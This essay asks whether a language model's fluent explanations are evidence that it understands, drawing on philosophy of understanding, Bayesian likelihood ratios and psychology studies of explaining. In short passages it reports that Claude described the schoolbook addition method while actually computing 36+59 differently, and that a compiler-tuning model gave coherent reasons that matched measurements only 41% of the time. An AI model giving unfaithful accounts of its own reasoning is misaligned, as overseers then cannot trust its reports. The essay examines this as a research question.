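# Does producing fluent explanations show that a model understands?

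## The question, and the argument from explanation to understanding

People who can explain a subject clearly and correctly usually understand it, and teachers rely on this when they test students by asking for explanations. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also explain clearly and, on most textbook subjects, correctly. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether a model's explanations are evidence of understanding in the way a person's are.

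The idea of examining a machine as one examines a student is about as old as the computer. Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by their conversation and likened the test to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an interrogator asks a witness why a sonnet says "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the witness answers that "a spring day" would not scan. A winter's day would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day too, and the witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought that a critic who heard a machine keep this up would stop calling it an easy contrivance. The follow-up questions matter most here, because a memorised recital would not cover them.

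The question matters in practice. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and receives an intriguing diagnosis. She consulted the model because the case was unusual, so she cannot tell from its 95% score on a medical benchmark whether to trust it on this patient. She wants to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related or is only repeating medical language, and often she has only its explanation to judge by.

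Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. As a working definition, to understand a subject is to have a connected set of abilities: explaining it, applying it, predicting what will happen, spotting errors and handling changed cases. Explaining is one of these abilities, so a good explanation is trivially some evidence of understanding. The doctor needs to know whether a model that explains well also has the other abilities.

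### What a language model learns from

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the function again. Developers train the function by running it over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit the text. Further training favours answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check for correctness.

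That body of text is full of explanations. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web pages by format. Encyclopedia-style articles made up 3.6%, tutorials another 3.6%, academic writing 2.7% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. Together these formats made up a little over a tenth of the collection, or about 21 billion tokens, which would take a person more than a century to read day and night. Developers often filter such collections for quality. After one widely used filter, which keeps the pages that score highest for educational value, the shares rose to 15.2%, 6.7%, 9.7% and 1.2%, about a third of the total. The categories are only a rough guide, since a cooking recipe counts as a tutorial and a blogger's careful account of tax law counts as a blog. Developers now train on much larger collections, with trillions of tokens.

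A model that explains photosynthesis well was trained on many versions of that explanation, written by people who understood photosynthesis. The model may not be copying any of them, but it had good explanations to learn from, whatever else it learned.

### Two kinds of explanation, and fluency

An explanation of a subject is a text about what something is, how it works or why it is so. An explanation of the model's own answer is its account of how or why it reached a particular output. The two are easy to confuse because the same words can serve as both. When a user asks Anthropic's model Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. But Queloz and Beckmann report that researchers who traced the computation found one pathway estimating a sum around 92 while another computed the last digit, 5. Claude's explanation is therefore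 correct about addition but false as an account of how the model got 95.

An explanation of an answer is faithful if it correctly describes what produced that answer. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) note that models' explanations of their own answers sound plausible and get high ratings from human judges, but that it is unclear how faithful they are. The argument below is about explanations of a subject rather than of a model's own answers, so someone could accept it and still distrust what a model reports about its own workings.

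Fluency is how smooth, coherent and well-worded a text is, whether or not it is true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes an experiment in which fluent explanations were often wrong. A language model tried to make computer programs run faster by changing how a compiler (the software that turns code into machine instructions) treated them, and it had to explain each change. The required format kept its reasoning orderly every time. The changes helped 72% of the time, but the stated reason matched the measurements only 41% of the time. On one program, the model attributed its gains to fewer cache misses, which occur when a processor has to wait for data from slower memory, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2% through all ten rounds. The best gain was only 1.3%. Someone who read the explanations without the measurements could not have told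 which ones were wrong.

### Producing, choosing and checking

Explaining a concept is one of the ways to show what one can do with it. One such concept is the haiku, a short poem whose three lines have five, seven and five syllables.

- **Generation** is producing an answer, example or explanation: writing a haiku about rain.
- **Discrimination** is picking the correct answer out of several candidates: saying which of three short poems is the haiku.
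- **Verification** is judging whether one given answer is correct: reading a single poem and saying whether it is a haiku.

Discrimination looks like verification, but it lets a test-taker compare several poems and choose by elimination or by spotting the odd one out, neither of which is possible with a single poem. In people, we expect all of these abilities to go together, so a teacher would be puzzled by a student who writes good haiku on request but cannot recognise one.

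### The argument in three premises

The reasoning that takes a reader from a model's explanation to its understanding usually goes unstated. Written out, it runs:

1. The model produces good explanations of a subject.
2. Among people, those who produce good explanations of a subject usually understand it.
3. The link that holds among people also holds for language models.

Hence the model's explanation is good evidence that it understands the subject.

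"Good" in premise 1 has to mean correct as well as fluent. The premise would be weaker if the explanations turned out to be wrong, or if readers had been rating the prose and not the content. It looks safe for well-documented concepts. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Those models are now several generations old. The compiler experiment is a reason not to extend the result to questions whose answers nobody has written down.

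Premise 2 is about people, and evidence about people could weaken it if it showed that good explainers fail to apply what they explained, or that listeners mistake confident bluffers for experts. Queloz and Beckmann call the inference from skill in explaining to skill in predicting or diagnosing "largely reliable" in the human case. The language-model researcher Nouha Dziri told the journalist Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, that for humans "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text." Her claim is too strong, because some students memorise definitions and standard problems and pass examinations without any deep understanding, as the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out. Premise 2 allows for such students because it includes the word "usually".

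Premise 3 extends the argument from people to machines, and most of the disagreement is about this step. Mancoridis and colleagues give a reason it might fail. They argue that examinations work on people because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write poems with the same fault, so one question exposes the error and an examiner can trust a short test. If models go wrong in other ways, for instance by defining the haiku correctly and then miscounting the syllables (a pattern the paper calls potemkin understanding), a test that is sound for people may not be sound for them. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures the ability it is said to measure. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that explanation remains a valid test of understanding when the examinee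 is a model.

Premise 3 would be weaker, then, if explaining were less closely tied to the other abilities in models than in people. In a second experiment, Chacón Sartori had a model adjust the settings that govern how a neural network trains. Its diagnoses matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its remedies worked only 60% of the time, the reverse of the compiler result. The evidence comes from only two tasks, and Chacón Sartori allows that the figures for explanations could be off by 10 to 15 points. Human engineers also diagnose faults correctly and then choose poor fixes. The results show that a model's ability to explain can differ from its ability to act, but without engineers' scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether the difference is larger than in people.

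### How much an explanation should count

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For explanations it is

likelihood ratio = P(good explanation, if there is understanding) ÷ P(good explanation, if there is none)

Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

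The following figures are invented for illustration; nobody has measured them. Suppose that students explain a topic well 80% of the time when they understand it and 10% of the time when they don't. A good explanation is then eight times as likely from a student who understands, so a teacher who began with even odds should become 89% confident that the student understands. Now suppose that a model explains well 95% of the time on topics it understands and 80% of the time on topics it doesn't. A good explanation is then only about 1.2 times as likely when the model understands, and even odds rise to just 54%. The model explains better than the students in both cases, but its explanations are much weaker evidence of understanding because it explains almost as well without it.

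The false-positive rate, which is how often a good explanation appears when there is no understanding, is what matters here. Changing the model's two numbers one at a time shows how unequal their effects are.

| Illustrative case | Good explanations with understanding | Good explanations without it | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Model | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
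| Model that never fails when it understands | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 56% |
| Model with half the false-positive rate | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 70% |
| Model with the student's false-positive rate | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |

If the model perfectly explained everything it understands, the gain would be two points, compared with thirty-six if its false-positive rate fell to the student's. Better explanations alone will therefore not settle the argument, and they could make it harder to settle if training also improves the model's explanations of what it does not understand.

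The starting odds also matter. If only one student in ten understands the topic, a good explanation with a ratio of 8 raises the probability of understanding to just 47%. Premise 2 may seem so secure partly because people are mostly asked to explain things they have studied.

A ratio near 1 is also no evidence against understanding. At 54%, the reader is roughly where they began and needs other evidence. On the same invented numbers, a poor explanation lowers a 50% probability of understanding to 18% for the student and 20% for the model. A model's poor explanation would therefore be about as strong evidence against understanding as a student's, even though its good explanation is very weak evidence for it. Queloz and Beckmann would object to that as well, because a model may contain a sound procedure and fail to use it in a given case, which would mean that 95% is too high.

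Much of the dispute over machine understanding can be restated as a dispute over the false-positive rate. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells it, the person gives fluent answers but understands nothing. Anyone persuaded that a computer is always in that position will expect equally good explanations with or without understanding, and so will put the ratio at 1. Mancoridis and colleagues, by contrast, define an ideal test for people as a set of questions that nobody could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Such a test would have a false-positive rate of zero, so passing it would be conclusive. The LessWrong objection about memorising students implies that no real examination has a false-positive rate of zero.

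For language models, the rate probably varies a good deal with the question. It should be high for photosynthesis, which thousands of pages explain, and lower for why one particular program ran faster this morning, which no page explains. On that kind of question, the model in the compiler experiment was wrong more often than right, so a correct explanation would be stronger evidence of understanding. Turing's interrogator sought the same kind of evidence by asking about a winter's day and Mr Pickwick, moving step by step towards questions that a parrot would not have heard.

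## What understanding requires beyond a correct explanation

A schoolgirl has memorised why London is warmer in June than in December. The Earth's axis is tilted, and in June the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes it more steeply and the days are longer. She recites this perfectly, but she can't say when summer comes in Sydney. When her teacher asks what the seasons would be like if the axis were upright, she repeats the same explanation.

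Nearly all philosophers who write about understanding would say that she has a correct explanation of the seasons but does not understand them. They disagree about what she lacks. Everything she said was true, and she may also have known it. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, imagines someone who learns from a reliable witness that a woman's coffee spilled because her knee jostled the table. That person now knows the cause of the spill, but might be unable to say whether the coffee would have spilled after a harder knock, or with no knock at all. Grimm doesn't suppose that many people are like this, but he uses the case to argue that answering such questions takes some mental work beyond accepting what the witness said.

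Philosophers also disagree about how much a person must grasp beyond the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports an example from the philosopher Bradford Skow, in which someone knows that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid but doesn't know how acid does that. Skow says this person doesn't understand why the paper turned red. Other philosophers reply that his standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook understands why her eyes are watering (she is chopping onions) without knowing any of the chemistry. It seems best to say that she understands a little and a chemist understands more.

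### Hills's six abilities

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills gives an unusually explicit account of what the schoolgirl can't do. She argues that people who understand why something is so have the link between the fact and its reason under their control. They believe both, and in the right circumstances they can also do six things, illustrated here with the seasons.

| Ability | With the seasons | Explaining? | New case? |
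|---|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow a teacher's account of the tilt | No | No |
| Explain in one's own words | Rephrase that account | Yes | No |
| Infer the fact from the reason | Work out from the June tilt that London is warm in June | No | No |
| Infer a similar fact from a similar reason | Work out that a planet with an upright axis has almost no seasons | No | Yes |
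| Give the reason for the fact | Name the tilt as the reason for London's warm June | Yes | No |
| Give a similar reason for a similar fact | Explain why Sydney is warm in December | Yes | Yes |

Three of the six abilities are abilities to explain something, but only one of those three involves a new case. The schoolgirl can name the tilt by reciting, and she could fake the rephrasing if she had memorised two versions. Reciting doesn't help her with Sydney or the upright planet. So an examiner who asks her to explain and then rephrase will learn little about the abilities that separate her from a classmate who understands.

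Hills applies the same reasoning to morality. Someone might accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a vague idea of how the reason supports the conclusion. That person could repeat the reason but not draw further conclusions from it.

### Connections, causes and skills

Grimm, Jonathan Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin would describe the schoolgirl's failure differently. They think understanding a subject means grasping how its parts are related, and she can produce sentences about tilt, sunlight and the length of days without seeing how they are connected. "Grasp" and "see" are metaphors, and Grimm tries to replace them with something definite. He compares mental grasping to working a simple lever system by hand. On his account, a person who grasps a system can anticipate whether and how a change in one part will change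 the others.

A false explanation can also be coherent. Grimm imagines a shaman in the café where the coffee spilled. The shaman has good reason to believe that he can move objects by willing it, perhaps because people have always humoured him, and he willed the cup to spill just before it did. His explanation fits everything else he believes. He can also use it to answer what-if questions. For example, he would say that the cup would have stayed upright if he had not willed it to spill. Grimm grants him "subjective understanding" but not "objective understanding", which also requires the explanation to be more or less correct.

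The shaman's case is a warning to anyone judging a fluent text, because coherence is all a reader can check from the text alone. Similarly, the model in Chacón Sartori's compiler experiment gave orderly reasons that were mostly wrong.

James Woodward and Michael Strevens tie understanding to causes. For Woodward, someone who understands can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Strevens focuses on the factors that make a difference to an outcome. The tilt of the Earth's axis accounts for nearly all of the difference between the seasons, and the Earth's distance from the Sun accounts for very little. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. A student who understands this can reject the popular idea that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, while a student who has only memorised a paragraph about the tilt may accept that idea as well.

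Henk de Regt treats understanding as skill in using a theory. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, he considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. A physicist who thinks of a gas as a swarm of molecules can say at once that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who can only put numbers into the formula will get the right pressure but may not expect the rise before calculating it.

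These accounts differ over whether a theory that is not strictly true can provide understanding. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, yet it seems to help physicists understand gases. Kvanvig holds that understanding requires truth. Elgin disagrees, and de Regt (2015) argues that understanding is a skill that people can exercise through idealised or even fictional models. Strevens offers a way to reconcile these views. He argues that the forces make no difference to the behaviour the law explains, so a law that sets them to zero leaves out nothing that matters to the explanation.

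Some philosophers think others overstate the role of abilities in understanding. Kareem Khalifa holds that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it, and the encyclopedia quotes him as calling the abilities involved "especially unspecial". Sullivan, in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, argues that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions take the same kind of ability as ordinary knowledge. Even to know that a traffic light is red, a driver must be able to tell if it changes. This objection matters less for testing than for theory, because Sullivan accepts that people who understand can do these things and denies only that they need a special kind of know-how. An examiner can still learn a good deal by changing something in the case and asking what follows.

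### Skill without words

Some people seem to understand things they can't explain, which is the reverse of the schoolgirl's case. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. One of his examples is a wit who makes good jokes and detects bad ones but cannot state any rules for doing either.

Ryle argued that intelligent action can't always begin with consulting a rule. Consulting a rule can itself be done intelligently or stupidly, so doing it intelligently would require consulting another rule first, and nobody could ever start. According to *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016), most philosophers now think that Carl Ginet answered this argument in 1975. Ginet pointed out that people use what they know without first thinking of it. For example, someone leaving a room knows that turning the doorknob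 will open the door, and simply turns it. If Ginet is right, a witty person may know the rules of joking in some unspoken way, even though he can't state them.

Whether his skill counts as understanding depends on what we mean by the word. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, lists three ways to show that you understand something: controlling it, predicting its behavior, and explaining it. Tacit understanding is enough for the first two. Scientists also need the third, because they have to put their understanding into words for others. Linda Zagzebski, however, ties understanding to the ability to give reasons, and it would be strange to say that somebody understood the American Civil War but could explain nothing about it.

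Both seem right about their own examples. Some kinds of understanding don't require the ability to explain, but it is hard to imagine understanding without it in subjects that people deal with mainly through words and theories. A poor explanation of how to ride a bicycle is therefore weak evidence against understanding, while a poor explanation of the causes of a war is much stronger evidence.

### Can words ever be enough?

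Ylikoski calls understanding a behavioural concept. He says that when we judge whether someone understands, we are asking what they can do, and that many different inner workings could support the same performance. In contrast, several philosophers and linguists have argued that a machine could talk as well as a person and still not understand.

The best known of these arguments is the Chinese room (1980), John Searle's case of the person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle later set out the reasoning in premises, which for language come to this:

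1. A computer program works on symbols only by their shape and order (syntax).
2. Understanding a language involves knowing what its symbols mean (semantics).
3. Working on shape and order is not sufficient for knowing what symbols mean.

So running a program is not sufficient for understanding a language, however good the answers are. The room is meant to make the third premise convincing, since the person inside has mastered the syntax without knowing what any of the symbols mean.

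The main reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the person may then contain a system that understands what he does not, and the debate has made little progress since.

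Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, looks instead at the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room. A Chinese questioner could ask for 7,823 + 4,567 or any other sum. No finite book can list them all, so the book must contain a method of adding. Choi concludes that it contains general knowledge, and that wherever we can specify what counts as a correct answer, the right arrangement of operations is all a system needs. The room is therefore much more capable than "shuffling symbols" suggests. But a pocket calculator also contains a method of adding, and Searle's supporters don't think it understands numbers. They hold that understanding requires more than general abilities, which for Searle meant the causal powers of a living brain. If they are right, neither a good explanation nor success on any other test of what a machine can do is evidence that it meets this additional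 requirement.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, are concerned with what a system can learn from text. Their argument runs roughly:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, chiefly what the speaker wants to communicate.
2. A model that learns only by predicting text has access only to the expressions.
3. No system can learn a relation if it has access to only one side of it.

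In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts to impersonate one of them. The octopus manages small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't offer anything useful, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

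Bender and Koller, unlike Searle, expected fluent systems to make mistakes when a conversation turned to something new. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the islander's message asking for help with a bear, and its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears. That counts against the prediction, though not decisively, because the web contains far more about bears than two islanders' messages would.

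The main reply disputes the third premise. People who live in the world wrote the text, so relations among words reflect relations among things, and a system can learn some of the relations among things from the text. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue similarly that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. The second premise also fits current models less well, because Bender and Koller confined their claim to training on text alone, and developers now also train models on images, people's ratings and the results of running code.

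### The machine that looks everything up

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), began by making the behavioural test as demanding as he could. Human judges are too easy to fool. A program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, passed for a psychiatrist in short conversations by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. Block therefore considered a stricter standard, the capacity to respond sensibly to anything that anyone might say. He then described a machine that would meet it for an hour:

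1. Programmers could in principle write down a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour and store them all in a machine.
2. The machine would then converse as sensibly as a person, whatever anyone said to it.
3. It would have no intelligence, since it would only look up what the programmers had written. Block compared it to a toaster.

Hence whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, and no conversation of that length could guarantee intelligence.

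The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 possible first words for a question, 10,000 possible second words and so on, which for a question of 20 words makes

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

possible strings. That is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish, so the figure is too high. A fairer one follows from an estimate that Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses for ordinary English, about 5 bits of information per word. That amounts to a choice among 32 equally likely words at each step, and 32²⁰ is still about 10³⁰. A model with a trillion internal numbers of 16 bits each has room for 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or one bit for every 80 million billion questions.

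Shieber asked how long a conversation such a machine could handle. He imagined it storing a bit in every Planck volume (an extremely small unit of space) of a sphere the size of the universe. Even that machine would last only 37 seconds at normal speaking speed, or about 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals take to cross it. A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. A machine a mile in radius, with a more reasonable storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, would run out after less than six seconds. Shieber calls a test that short "no Turing Test at all" (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015).

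Block could accept all these figures, because he was asking what intelligence is, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. The figures matter more to someone weighing evidence, because they mean that long, sensible answers to new questions almost never come from storage alone. Such answers are therefore strong evidence that a system is doing something more general. Choi uses the same contrast to define memorising as needing more storage for every further answer, and knowing a subject as having one fixed mechanism that keeps giving correct answers as the number of questions grows. For example, a child who has learned a times table has memorised some products, while a child who has learned long multiplication can work out any product.

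### Why popular explanations are different

The counting argument assumes questions that range over everything people could sensibly ask, but requests for explanations cover a narrower range. People repeatedly ask why the sky is blue, how vaccines work and what causes inflation, and they word each question in thousands of ways that call for the same answer. A machine could store one good explanation per topic and a way of matching questions to topics, instead of a reply to each wording.

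That takes little room. A hundred thousand explanations of 500 words each contain 50 million words, which at Shieber's 5 bits per word is 250 million bits, or about 31 megabytes. The trillion-number model could hold tens of thousands of times more. Matching the wordings to the topics is harder, and Weizenbaum's keywords would not be enough. Language models are very good at it, but it is a skill with wording, and a system could have it without being able to work out anything about the sky, vaccines or inflation.

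Language models learn from text that contains many correct explanations of the seasons. We should therefore expect a model to explain the seasons correctly whether it has stored an explanation or learned something more general.

Hills's new cases run into the same difficulty. Sydney's summer was new to the schoolgirl, who had memorised a paragraph about London, but it is widely discussed on the web, and so are planets without a tilt. To find a case that is new to a model, an examiner has to work harder, and could describe an invented planet whose axis tilts by only ten degrees and which comes twice as close to its star in the northern winter as in the northern summer. The change in distance alone would give the north about four times as much light in winter, easily enough to outweigh the slight tilt, so winter would be its warm season. A memorised explanation of the Earth's seasons gives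 the wrong answer here, while someone who understands why the tilt matters on Earth can work out why it matters less on this planet.

### The working definition

The working definition of understanding here is a connected set of abilities, of which explaining is only one. The abilities are connected because they draw on the same grasp of the subject. For example, a person who explains London's summer by Earth's tilt also uses the tilt to work out when Sydney has summer. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a system can understand the seasons well but inflation badly.

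Under this definition, it does not matter how a system acquired its abilities. Kvanvig imagines a history book that is accurate by accident, and he holds that a reader could still come to understand Comanche history from it. Others find that absurd, and Duncan Pritchard insists that the accuracy must not be a fluke. But Grimm observes that we don't treat practical skills this way. If Paul learned to fix a computer by luck, he can still fix it. By the same reasoning, the fact that a model learned by predicting text does not show that it lacks these abilities.

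The definition leaves open Block's question of whether inner workings matter in their own right. Queloz and Beckmann think that for AI they do. Inner workings matter at least as evidence of whether a system will cope with untested cases. The definition also leaves open whether a model's words mean anything to the model, which is what Searle's supporters most want to know.

This account also leaves open whether understanding requires conscious experience. People often feel a click when something becomes clear, but De Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and Ylikoski treats it as a fallible signal, since people sometimes have it and turn out to be wrong. These points don't show that a being with no experience at all could understand anything. Readers who think it could not can take "understanding" here to mean the abilities alone. The doctor with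 the puzzling patient needs to know about those abilities, because if the model's diagnosis rests on a sound grasp of the disease, she can rely on it whether or not the model felt anything.

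## Why explaining well is evidence of understanding in people

Teachers assume that a pupil who explains the seasons well can usually also say when summer comes in Sydney. The second premise of the argument holds only if pupils who merely recite, like the schoolgirl, are rare. Psychologists have tested parts of the teachers' assumption by scoring people's explanations and comparing the scores with how the same people do on other tasks.

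### Do good explainers do well at other things?

Modrek and Lombrozo (2024), in *Allow Me to Explain*, used data on 127 New York pupils aged 10 to 12. Each pupil spent about an hour working out which of four factors (fitness, education, family size and parents' health) affected astronauts' performance in a simulator. The pupils compared the records of individual astronauts, and after each factor an interviewer asked them how they had reached their conclusion. Their explanations could earn up to three points: one for giving any reason, one for referring to the records and one for using the records correctly throughout. The average score was 1.1.

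Among pupils with the same earlier test scores, those who explained better did better in the next year's state tests. One extra point for explaining, about one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread), went with an extra 0.15 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.13 in English. That is less than a tenth of a mark on tests scored from 1 to 4. Pupils' earlier scores were about five times as strong a predictor of their results as their explaining was.

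The effects are small partly because Modrek and Lombrozo asked what an explanation adds once the earlier scores are known. A teacher meeting a pupil for the first time has no earlier scores and could learn more from the explanation. Most pupils in the study also scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences.

A bigger limitation is that the astronaut task had almost nothing in common with the tests. The result suggests that children who explain well are good learners in general, but it can't show that a child who explains fractions well understands fractions. The score also mixes how well children explain with how willing they are to explain. A child could earn the first point by saying that fit people find things easier, without looking at any records, and that point alone predicted later results.

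The second study in the paper was much larger but did not measure the quality of pupils' explanations. It asked 20,384 pupils, mostly aged 15, how often they did things like "I interpret data and explain what the results mean", from never to all of the time. Pupils who reported explaining more often scored slightly higher in both subjects than their earlier results predicted, by about 0.06 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in reported explaining. The lower ends of both confidence intervals were barely above zero.

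In *Selective effects of explanation on learning during early childhood*, Legare and Lombrozo (2014) report a smaller experiment with younger children that comes closer to what a teacher wants to know. They showed 87 children aged three to six a toy machine in which a crank turned a fan through a set of gears, and asked each child to explain or describe it. Thirty-eight children said something about how it worked, for example that moving the handle made the fan turn, and the other 49 said something else. Later the children got a box of new parts and three minutes to build their own machine.

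| | Built a machine that worked | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the first machine | 32 | 6 |
| Did not explain it | 27 | 22 |

These counts give a real likelihood ratio to set beside the invented ones earlier. Of the 59 children who built a working machine, 54% had explained the first one, compared with 21% of the 28 who failed:

likelihood ratio = (32 ÷ 59) ÷ (6 ÷ 28) ≈ 2.5

An explanation would therefore raise a 50% chance to about 72%. Age doesn't account for the whole difference. Older children were better at both explaining and building, but the ratio is still about 2.5 among the three- and four-year-olds and 1.9 among the five- and six-year-olds. The numbers are small, though, and the overall ratio would drop to 1.7 if three more of the children who failed had explained the machine.

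A ratio of 2.5 is well below the 8 in the invented student example. But Legare and Lombrozo counted any remark about how the parts worked as an explanation, and a stricter standard might have separated the children better. More than half of the children who gave no explanation still built a working machine, showing, like Ryle's wit, a skill they had not put into words.

### Explaining also helps people learn

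The main claim in the best-known research on explaining is that people learn more when they explain. This doesn't make an explanation a sign that they have learned, because people can also give explanations before they understand the material.

Part of the benefit of explaining comes from producing something yourself. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) had people either read pairs of words such as "rapid" and "fast", or see "rapid" and come up with a synonym starting with "f". In all five experiments, people remembered the words they produced better than the words they read. Bertsch and colleagues (2007) later combined 86 studies of this generation effect and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. The effect is on memory, and someone who remembers "fast" better doesn't understand the word any better.

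The self-explanation effect bears more directly on understanding. Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) recorded eight students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The four who later did best on test problems (82% correct) had explained the steps to themselves about fifteen times per example, compared with about three times for the other four (46% correct). Nobody had told the students to explain, so the better ones may have explained more because they already understood more. People usually cite this study to show that explaining helps students understand, but it is equally consistent with explaining being a sign that they already do.

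Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) then controlled who explained by asking 14 eighth-graders to explain a text about the circulatory system to themselves, sentence by sentence, while ten others read it twice. The explainers gained 32% between tests before and after the reading, and the others gained 22%. As Modrek and Lombrozo point out, the explainers with the highest and lowest standardised test scores gained about equally, so the method didn't work only for able pupils.

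Legare and Lombrozo showed the same with the toy machine in a separate experiment on 95 children. They assigned each child either to look at the machine for 40 seconds or to say how it worked. They then removed a gear and asked the child to pick a replacement, and later to rebuild the machine. On these two tasks, the children who had to explain averaged 1.04 out of 2, and those who only looked averaged 0.49. But the explainers were worse at remembering the missing gear's colour and which decorations went where (0.46 against 0.89).

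Explaining, then, seems to direct attention to how things work and away from some other details. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, suggest that it also makes people look for general patterns. They showed adults eight robots of two invented types, "glorps" and "drents". Body shape was the obvious clue, but it was right for only six of the eight. Foot shape, pointy for glorps and flat for drents, was a subtler clue that was right for all of them. People who had to explain why each robot was a glorp or a drent were more likely to find the rule about feet than people who had to describe the robots.

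If explaining makes people look for patterns that also cover other cases, someone who has worked out an explanation has already done part of the work of handling a new case. That would be one reason why people who explain something well also tend to handle new cases well. This reason doesn't apply to the schoolgirl, because she didn't work anything out.

A pupil who works out the seasons aloud on Monday will usually know them better on Tuesday. A language model gets only part of this benefit. Its own words become part of its input, so an explanation early in a conversation can improve its later answers. But explaining doesn't change the model's weights, so the improvement doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it.

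### Why a good explanation is hard to fake

Three facts about people keep the false-positive rate low, and they carry over to language models to different degrees.

People usually find it harder to recall something than to recognise it, though psychologists have found conditions in which people recall words they fail to recognise. *Fifty Years of Memory for Names and Faces* (Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger, 1975) found that people could recognise about nine in ten of their high-school classmates' portraits decades after leaving, but could name only a small fraction of the class from memory. Similarly, a pupil who faintly remembers a term may tick the right box in a multiple-choice test but be unable to write a paragraph about it. A pupil who guesses will also tick the right one of four boxes a quarter of the time, but is very unlikely to write a correct paragraph by luck.

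Like people, models don't write correct paragraphs by luck. People find it harder to recall an explanation than to recognize one, but this difference may not apply to models. Models are trained to predict the next word, which is much closer to writing an explanation than to choosing one from a list, so we can't assume that writing is the harder task for them.

People also forget exact wording quickly. Sachs (1967) played recorded passages to listeners and then asked whether a sentence they saw was identical to one they had heard. After another 80 syllables, less than half a minute of speech, the listeners mostly missed changes in wording but still caught changes in meaning. So a pupil who explains something well a week after the lesson has probably rebuilt the explanation from its meaning. Learning a long text by heart is possible but takes great effort. Seamon and colleagues (2010) describe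 a man who began memorizing Milton's *Paradise Lost* at 58 and needed nine years to learn its 10,565 lines.

This reason is much weaker for models, which can store long texts word for word. Cooper and colleagues (2025) estimated that Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce passages of 50 tokens at least half the time. It had memorised far less of most other books.

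A pupil who neither remembers nor understands a subject can still make up an explanation, but doing it well takes effort. The explanation has to sound right and fit what the pupil has already said, and every "why?" from the examiner adds another answer to keep consistent. Some people manage it, and can even explain made-up concepts convincingly. A model can do it easily, because it needs about as much computation to write a false sentence as a true one.

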